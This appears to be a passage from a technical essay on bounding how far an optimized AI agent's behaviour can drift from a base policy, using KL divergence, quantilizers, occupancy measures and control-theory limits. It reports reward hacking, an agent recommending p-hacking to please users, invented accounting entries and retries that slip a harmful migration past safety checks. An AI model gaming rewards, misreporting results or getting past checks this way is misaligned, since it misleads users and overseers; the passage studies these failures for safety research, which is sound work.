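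*Agentic-R* (2026) trains the agent with the retriever held fixed, then trains the retriever on the trained agent's runs, and repeats. Within one round of agent training, the old and new policies use the same retriever, so the action terms give the exact distance between them. Comparing the final agent and retriever with the starting pair requires environment terms as well, because training also changed the retriever's weights.

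### Tools that return the best of many attempts

Some tools make many attempts and return one result. A coding tool may write fifty patches and return the one that passes the most tests, and a database client may silently repeat a query until it succeeds. The log shows one call and one result, but not the number of attempts or the rule for choosing among them.

These omissions cancel if the tool treats both policies alike, but suppliers often update their tools. Suppose the coding tool tried $M$ patches when testers measured the base policy and tries $N$ patches now. If no two patches tie, the same calculation as for the best of $N$ runs gives an environment term per call of

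$$\ln\frac{N}{M}-1+\frac{M}{N}$$

Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 1,024 adds 3.2 nats per call, even if the agent has not changed. If the agent sets the number of attempts itself, that number is part of its action.

As with whole runs, the number of attempts gives only a ceiling, which ties can lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out that researchers commonly use $\ln N-(N-1)/N$ as if it were the exact divergence. Its counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The tool returns the worse one only if all $N$ attempts produce it, so the true divergence is

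$$\ln 2-h\!\left(2^{-N}\right)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with the given probability. This never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit. If half of all candidate patches work and the tests can't tell the working ones apart, a tool that tries a million patches adds 1 bit, not 18.6.

The order of the two distributions also matters much more here than in the web-shop examples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the equivalent bound with the single draw first and the selected output second as $N-1-\ln N$, which is about a million nats for the solver. The bound is so large because a single draw usually produces a route that the solver would almost never return.

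### An agent that asks repeatedly and uses one answer

An agent can also select results itself, by querying a random tool several times and using the answer it prefers. As with retries that the agent chooses, the log is complete only if it includes every query.

Suppose an agent tests whether a new checkout page increases sales. The page has no effect, but each analysis of the data has an independent 5% chance of showing one. After a negative result, the base policy tries again one time in ten. The optimized agent always tries again, up to 20 analyses in total, so it finds an "effect" 64% of the time. It runs an average of 11.8 analyses beyond the first, and each adds $\ln 10$ nats to its divergence from the base policy, for a total of 27 nats. If only the last analysis is logged, the measured divergence is 1.2 nats, all in the environment terms.

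Statisticians call this practice p-hacking, and there is some evidence that agents encourage it. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff run experiments on two versions of a product. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The paper links this to language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and notes that agents make each extra comparison very easy to run.

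On the other hand, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results in two case studies. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative findings. Two cases are too few to show how common either behaviour is. The researchers reached their conclusion using the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and a finished paper alone would not have supported it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes a similar point about human researchers. When they try many configurations of a language model and report only one, a reader can't distinguish the result from a real discovery. The paper proposes committing to an analysis for a model that nobody can query yet.

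Measuring this selection requires logging more than the text of each call. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can make after seeing results, including switching model versions, tuning the random seed, running a variable number of completions, and excluding some of them. If an agent makes any of these choices, they are also actions and need to be logged.

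### What to compare against

The divergence in the solver example depends on what the base policy could use. The table shows the total divergence in bits when the optimized agent always calls the solver once.

| Base policy | Action terms | Environment terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls the same solver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls the same solver in 1 run of 100 | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Calls a solver that returns one random route, in 1 run of 100 | 6.6 | 18.6 | 25.2 |
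| Has no solver | Infinite | – | Infinite |

One way to deal with this is to treat the tool as part of the agent and count its internal choices as actions. This is right for a tool that developers optimize together with the agent, such as the retriever in *Agentic-R* or the jointly trained searcher. It requires probabilities for the tool's choices, which developers can compute for their own sub-agent but can't get from an outside search company. It also doesn't change the measurement when both policies share the tool.

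To measure the search done by a shared tool, the analyst has to compare it with a plainer reference version. With $K$ for the real tool and $K_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the total becomes

$$\text{action terms}+\sum_t\mathbb{E}_P\Big[D\big(K(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t)\,\|\,K_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The measured distance depends on the reference. The solver is 18.6 bits from a tool that returns one random route, but only 14.6 bits from one that returns the best of 16. An analyst who wants to reuse safety evidence about the base policy should choose the version of the tool that the testers observed. A random candidate is a better reference for measuring how much search went into a result. In either case, the report needs to name the reference, because the distance is hard to interpret without it.

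Testers also need to decide in advance which tools the base policy can use. Giving it the same tools as the agent, with the same descriptions and call limits, keeps the divergence finite. But a language model may behave differently once its prompt describes a solver, so testers would have to run the base again instead of reusing old runs without the solver.

The easiest remedy is to leave the tool out of the sum and report its selection separately. Beside the action terms, the report would list each tool's version, how many candidates it considers, and how it scores them. This avoids choosing an arbitrary reference tool, but it depends on suppliers disclosing those details, and a candidate count can greatly overstate the amount of selection, as the two-output example shows. Separate reporting is probably the best default, but a full calculation against a reference tool is worth the effort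 when one tool does most of the searching.

### How much a few informed actions can achieve

Powerful tools let an agent achieve a lot with actions that add little to the divergence. A result from control theory separates what a controller achieves by using information from what its available actions would achieve anyway. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a system in an uncertain state $X$, a controller that makes one choice $C$, and the resulting state $X'$. They measure the controller's effect by the fall in the state's entropy, $\Delta H=H(X)-H(X')$. An open-loop controller chooses without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller looks first. The theorem states that

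$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\;\le\;\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C)$$

The first term on the right is the largest entropy reduction that any open-loop choice can achieve from any starting distribution. The second is the mutual information between the state and the choice, which for a single step is the directed information from observations to actions. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore reduce entropy by at most one bit beyond the open-loop maximum.

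Suppose a setting on the web-shop server is on or off with equal probability, and the agent can only flip it or leave it. If the agent acts without reading the setting, it can't make the setting any more predictable. If it reads the setting first, it can make sure it ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd work out the same case with an unreliable sensor in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, the agent gathers 0.53 bits of information and can remove the same amount of uncertainty.

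The proof handles each choice separately. Once the controller has settled on $C=c$, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of states, $p(x\mid c)$, so it can't reduce their entropy by more than the open-loop maximum. Averaging over the choices gives

$$H(X')\;\ge\;H(X'\mid C)\;\ge\;H(X\mid C)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

and subtracting both ends from $H(X)$ gives the theorem, because $H(X)-H(X\mid C)$ is the mutual information.

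A tool's contribution is part of the open-loop term. *Proof Explained*, a forum post on the theorem, describes a system that stays as it is unless the controller picks one particular action, which sends every state to the same final state. For the web shop, that action could be a command that restores last night's backup. If the server is equally likely to be in any of 32 configurations, the command removes 5 bits of uncertainty, and the agent doesn't need to know which configuration the server was in.

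If the base policy ignores its observations, the action terms are at least as large as the directed information. By the theorem, the agent's entropy reduction over one step can then exceed the open-loop maximum by at most the action term in bits. This limit doesn't hold when the base policy reads its observations. For example, if the base checks the setting and turns it off, as the agent does, the action term is zero, but the agent still removes one bit of uncertainty.

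A small amount of information can have a large effect without violating the theorem. Suppose a server accepts a million-bit update only if it comes with the right key, which is 50 random bits. An agent that guesses the key succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$, so on average it writes about a billionth of a bit, while an agent that has read the key writes the whole million. The theorem still holds because the open-loop maximum covers every starting distribution, including one in which the key has a single known value. A controller that always sends that key can then overwrite a million bits without observing anything, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at least a million before the agent has gathered any information.

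*Proof Explained* shows that the inequality is false if the open-loop term uses only the actual starting distribution. In one of its systems, the controller has to match a 5-bit string. A correct match produces 00000, and a wrong one produces a random string other than 00000. If the starting string is one of two, with equal probability, the best blind guess raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.5. A controller that knows the starting string brings the entropy to zero, so from this start one bit of information lowers the final entropy by 3.5 bits compared with the best blind guess.

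We can also use the theorem in reverse to infer from outcomes the least information an agent must have used, but the estimate may be far too low. In another of the post's examples, a policy observes four bits of a random 5-bit string and reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. An open-loop policy can reduce it by at most 1 bit, so the theorem proves only that the policy used at least 1.17 bits, although it used 4.

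Entropy also doesn't measure whether the final state is good. Wiping the server's disk leaves all 32 configurations in the same empty state, which counts as a full 5-bit reduction. Touchette and Lloyd say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions. The theorem covers a single action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback.

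In the example of the key, the agent's divergence depends on how it got the key, even though it goes on to write the same million bits either way. If the agent opened a file and found the key there, typing it adds little to the action terms, because a base policy that had read the same file would probably type it too. Most of the divergence then comes from the decision to open the file, which adds 6.9 nats if the base policy does that one time in a thousand. If the agent learned the key during training and types it without having seen it in the run, the base policy could only have guessed it, and the action terms rise by 50 bits, or 34.7 nats.

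## What the total says about risk

A small divergence limits how much more common any harm can become, so evidence about the base policy can carry over to the optimized agent. We can calculate this limit from the total if the total accounts for any selection and we have a reliable estimate of how often the base policy causes the harm.

### From nats to probabilities

Let $f(\tau)$ be anything that a trajectory determines, such as whether the customer database survived the run. The data-processing inequality states that the distribution of $f$ can't differ more between two agents than their trajectories do:

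$$D\big(f(P)\,\|\,f(P_0)\big)\;\le\;D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

By the chain rule, grouping trajectories by their outcome can only lower the divergence, as with merged tokens, so the total is an upper bound on the divergence between outcomes. Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2025), in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use the inequality to replace a divergence they can't compute with a larger one in which the shared dynamics cancel. They warn that lowering such an upper bound doesn't always lower the quantity it bounds. A smaller total can therefore occur alongside a higher rate of a particular harm.

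When both agents face the same kernel and nobody selects among runs, the right side is the sum of the action terms, which I'll call $B$. The distribution of any outcome can move by at most $B$, even if the environment ultimately determines the outcome.

Now take an event that happens with probability $p$ under the base policy and $q$ under the optimized agent. The inequality becomes

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;B$$

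The left side equals $q\ln\frac1p+(1-q)\ln\frac1{1-p}-h(q)$, where $h$ is the coin entropy from the previous section. The middle term is never negative and $h(q)$ is at most $\ln 2$, so

$$q\;\le\;\frac{B+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

If the base policy causes the event once in a million runs, then with a total of 1 nat the optimized agent can cause it in at most about 12% of runs, and with 10 nats in at most about 77%. Solving the first inequality numerically lowers these limits to 9.5% and 76%. At 13.8 nats (the natural logarithm of a million) or more, the optimized agent could cause the event in every run.

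These limits are high because the divergence is an average over runs. An agent can cause the event deliberately in 9.5% of its runs and copy the base policy exactly in the rest. The log ratio is about 11.5 in the harmful runs, but they are rare enough that the average over all runs is only 1 nat.

Testers also rarely know that a rate is as low as one in a million. If 3,000 runs of the base policy show no harm, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate of harm is below one in a thousand. At that rate, a total of 1 nat allows the agent to cause harm in up to 22% of runs. At 200 nats, roughly the scale of the Terminal-Bench estimates, the bound restricts only events that the base policy would produce less than once in $10^{87}$ runs.

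When chance decides the outcome, the bound can be much too high. Suppose an untested patch to the web shop destroys the customer database one time in a hundred. The base policy pushes the patch in 10% of runs and the optimized agent in 50%, so the rate of disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. With an action total of 0.51 nats, the bound is 17%. But even an agent that always pushed the patch would cause a disaster in only 1% of runs, because it can't influence whether the patch destroys the database.

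The bound can fail if the total leaves out selection. Suppose a data migration destroys customer records only if it gets past 20 automatic checks, each of which misses the problem with probability 1/2. With one attempt at each check, it gets past all of them about once in a million runs. Now suppose a harness treats each block as a technical fault, restores the saved state and tries that check up to four times. The agent is the base policy itself, so the action total is zero. The exact inequality then limits the probability of harm to one in a million, and the simpler formula limits it to 5%. But with retries, the migration passes each check with probability 15/16 and destroys the records in 28% of runs. The selection term is 5.3 nats, and including it raises the simpler formula's limit to 43%, so the bound holds.

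### The average and the worst case

A cap on the largest log ratio gives a much stronger guarantee than a cap on the average. Define

$$M=\max_\tau\,\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)}$$

If $M$ is the largest log ratio of any trajectory's probability under the agent to its probability under the base policy, then each trajectory is at most $e^M$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. Summing over the trajectories in any event $E$ gives $P(E)\le e^M P_0(E)$. The average of any non-negative cost is also at most $e^M$ times its average under the base policy. When the agent and the base policy share a transition kernel, the environment's probabilities cancel within each trajectory, so $M$ is the largest sum of action log ratios along any possible path.

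The table shows how common a one-in-a-million event can become under each kind of limit.

| Limit (nats) | Limit on the KL divergence | Limit on the maximum log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

In the two-decision web-shop example, the largest log ratio is 3.81 nats, for the run in which the patch works and the agent keeps the administrator account. No outcome can therefore be more than 45 times as common as it was under the base policy. This outcome reaches that limit, rising from 0.2% of runs to 9%. The KL total of 0.69 nats alone would allow a rise to about 22%.

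Developers can't determine the maximum ratio from logs, because a sample may miss rarer runs with larger ratios. They have to build the cap into the way the agent chooses actions.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the maximum log ratio is $\ln(1/q)$. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a maximum log ratio of 2.3 nats, and its expected cost is at most ten times the base distribution's.

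A KL limit of 2.3 nats is far weaker than the quantilizer's limit. It would let an agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 20%, while the quantilizer can't raise it above one in 100,000.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy for someone who knows almost nothing about the cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem for an agent whose stated reward omits part of what its designer wants. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, and its average under the base distribution isn't too low, no strategy guarantees more than a quantilizer does. If there is a limit on how bad the omitted part can be but not on how good, either imitation or optimization guarantees more than quantilizing. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything.

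The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes at every step. Twenty choices from the top 10% can make a sequence of actions $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI's account lists repeated games among situations that quantilizers handle badly. Carey therefore treats the agent's whole policy as a single action. In a random environment, choosing a policy is very different from ranking finished runs.

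Suppose an agent prepares a company's accounts and scores 1 if the books balance. In one run out of ten, the bank's data is complete and the books balance without an invented entry. In the other runs, data is missing. The base policy then usually reports the gap, but one time in a thousand it invents an entry to make the books balance. Invented entries therefore appear in 0.09% of base runs. If we keep only the runs with balanced books, about a tenth of the total, invented entries appear in 0.9% of them, about ten times the base rate, consistent with the guarantee.

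An agent that copies the kept runs does far worse because, like the imitators discussed earlier, it can't copy the luck of those runs. In every kept run with missing data, the agent had invented an entry, so the copying agent always invents one when data is missing. It invents entries in 90% of its runs, a thousand times the base rate.

To rank policies instead, we can imagine that the base policy draws a complete plan before each run, which specifies its response to every possible history. One plan in a thousand invents entries when data is missing. These plans score 1 on average and the others score 0.1, so all the inventing plans are in the top tenth and make up 1% of it. An agent that draws from this top tenth invents entries in 0.9% of its runs. Because each plan's score is averaged over the environment's randomness, the whole factor of ten applies to the agent's own choices. With a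 simulator, developers could approximate this ranking by fixing the seed for the agent's random choices and running it on many environment schedules, which takes many runs per plan.

Carey's experiments built quantilizers using the shortcut of training agents to imitate the top-ranked human demonstrations. They covered two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed reward. In one task, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel forward. Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than they did. But only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the results give the theory only weak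 support.

### Should we compare states instead of actions?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that comparing action probabilities is the wrong way to prevent reward hacking. Reward hacking, as the paper defines it, occurs when an agent trained on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, does worse on the real goal than the base policy. In the paper's diabetes simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its action probabilities look similar, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

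They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure $\mu$ is the distribution of the states and actions that a policy visits, with less weight on later steps. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ over what the base policy visits. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)}\Big)$$

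With $r=0.9$ and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.63 standard deviations when the $\chi^2$ divergence is 1. Once the divergence reaches 5.3, a true gain is no longer guaranteed. Sun and colleagues prove an inequality between $\chi^2$ and KL divergence for trajectories, and it holds for any two distributions. A KL divergence of 2 nats between the occupancy measures therefore implies a $\chi^2$ divergence of at least 6.4, which is too large for the guarantee to hold.

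Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by training policies on flawed proxies, with a penalty on either action or occupancy divergence. They used both KL and $\chi^2$ divergence and ran five random seeds per setting. The table shows the median true reward for the best penalty of each type. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty |
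|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the action penalty left performance close to the base policy's. The comparison gives occupancy some advantage, because the table reports the best of four occupancy penalties but the best of only two action penalties. One of the four, which compared states without actions, did much worse in traffic than either action penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each penalty at its best strength, but a developer can't choose the strength that way without observing the true reward.

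The glucose example is a strong objection to averages per step, but it does not undermine the action total. To see why, pick a random step of the run, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for step $t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The occupancy measure is the distribution of the state and action at that step, and the history up to that step determines both. The data-processing inequality then gives

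$$D(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)\;\le\;\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The right side is the discounted sum of the action terms. The action penalty in the experiments is $1-\gamma$ times this sum, or a hundredth of it when $\gamma=0.99$. Small changes at every step can therefore move the patient a long way, but their sum limits how far.

Xie and colleagues prove a related bound from the per-step average, taken with the old policy first. The share of visited states in which any given event occurs can shift by at most $\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the square root of that average. With $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 140, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative when the average is above about 0.00005 nats per step.

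Rescaling doesn't explain the experimental results, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty. A more likely reason is that the action total penalises every change in behaviour, so a limit strict enough to prevent harm can also block most improvements. The occupancy measure puts a smaller penalty on changes that lead to familiar states.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost every penalty on action distributions fails to guarantee a gain in true reward, because a state the base policy rarely visits can be arbitrarily bad. For runs of limited length, capping the maximum log ratio of the whole run at $M$ avoids this problem. The cap keeps the $\chi^2$ divergence between occupancy measures below $e^M-1$, so their theorem about that divergence applies.

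For language-model agents, the occupancy measure helps only if the state leaves out part of the history, and someone has to decide which part. If the state is the full history, the last inequality becomes an equality and the two approaches give the same KL divergence. A glucose level is a natural summary for a patient, but it's much less clear what to keep from a terminal session in which any file might matter later. Laidlaw and colleagues also need a second neural network to estimate the occupancy divergence, while the action terms don't require one.

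The two measures are the same when a chatbot writes a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as training moves to multi-turn conversations and tool use. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition of a correlated proxy.

Researchers compared visited states before they used the comparison against reward hacking. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), first presented in 2019, used it to stabilise training on old data. The paper's practical algorithm penalises the sum of the discounted log ratios of the current and later actions. It raised scores in 35 of 58 Atari games and lowered them in 14, but these experiments don't test safety.

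### A base policy that has only learned to imitate

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* raises a different problem. Its KL limit already counts only actions, and it takes the worst case over the observations the agent might receive. But the base policy is usually a model that learned to predict people's behaviour, so limiting divergence from it doesn't limit divergence from the people themselves.

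Suppose a human operator never deletes the customer database, but the model that learned from the operator gives deletion a probability of 0.5%. The operator is 0.005 nats from the model, so the model is a good imitation. An agent identical to the model is zero nats from it but infinitely far from the operator.

The paper's main theorem shows that the gap can be large in new situations. It considers an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the operator and prefers short ones. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the predictor must still give the second one some weight. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, an agent that switches adds at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats,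 to the total, and continuing the new behaviour adds almost nothing more. This holds for any episode length and any amount of past data. Simple unprecedented events become rarer with more data, but the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest one grows extremely slowly.

One experiment tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral as both the base policy and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, giving the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget at the start, and staying silent after that added little to the total. With a budget of 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably.

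GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total budget the same lowered the divergence per token, but empty replies were just as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

Ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base policy shows it once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers think it implausible that human teachers fall silent in this way even that often, so the agent was probably further from the teachers than from the model. This agrees with the event bound, whose accuracy depends on the estimate of the base rate $p$. Measuring $p$ by testing the model itself avoids the gap between the model and the teachers, but only in the kinds of situation the tests covered.

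The evidence is limited. The researchers did seven training runs and discarded one because its agent had learned too little. The silent policy wasn't dangerous. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't verify the theorem's claim that high-reward behaviour tends to be simple.

The proposed remedy is to keep the KL limit but change the base policy to a pessimistic imitator. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help. With high probability, an agent is at least as far from this base as from the real operator, so limiting its distance from the base also limits its distance from the operator. The agent then can't take any action the operator would never take. Nobody yet knows how to compute such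 an imitator for a large model.

### Limits that still work in long runs

Long runs accumulate large totals, so a strict limit on the total leaves little room for useful change. A run of 25,000 tokens stays within 1 nat only if it averages at most 0.00004 nats per token, and the estimate for the trained Terminal-Bench agent was over 200 times higher.

One option is to set a budget for the whole episode, as the researchers did with Mixtral. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but a weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They then designed the policy network so that its divergence from the base can't exceed a number it receives as input. A per-episode budget still has to account for the number of episodes. At 0.1 nats per run, a one-in-a-million event can reach 1.2% of runs, so an agent at that limit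 would probably cause it at least once in a hundred runs.

A second option is to tighten the measure by merging actions that have the same effect, such as different wordings of one request. The smaller total still bounds every outcome that depends only on the merged actions and shared chance. If only one command matters, such as issuing a refund, we can just compare how often each agent uses it.

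Some alternatives to KL are no tighter. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If it is limited to 0.01, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy can happen in 1% of runs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also proves that an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, even if the base policy imitates people perfectly.

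The third option is to restrict what the agent can do. If the base policy gives every permitted option a probability of at least 0.1, each decision has a log ratio of at most 2.3. An agent that makes two such decisions and otherwise follows the base policy can't make any outcome more than 100 times as common. With ten decisions the factor is ten billion, so this restriction helps only if the agent makes few consequential choices. Removing an option from both the agent and the base policy is a stronger restriction, but it prevents only the action, not its result. An agent without a delete command may still be able to overwrite every record with blanks.
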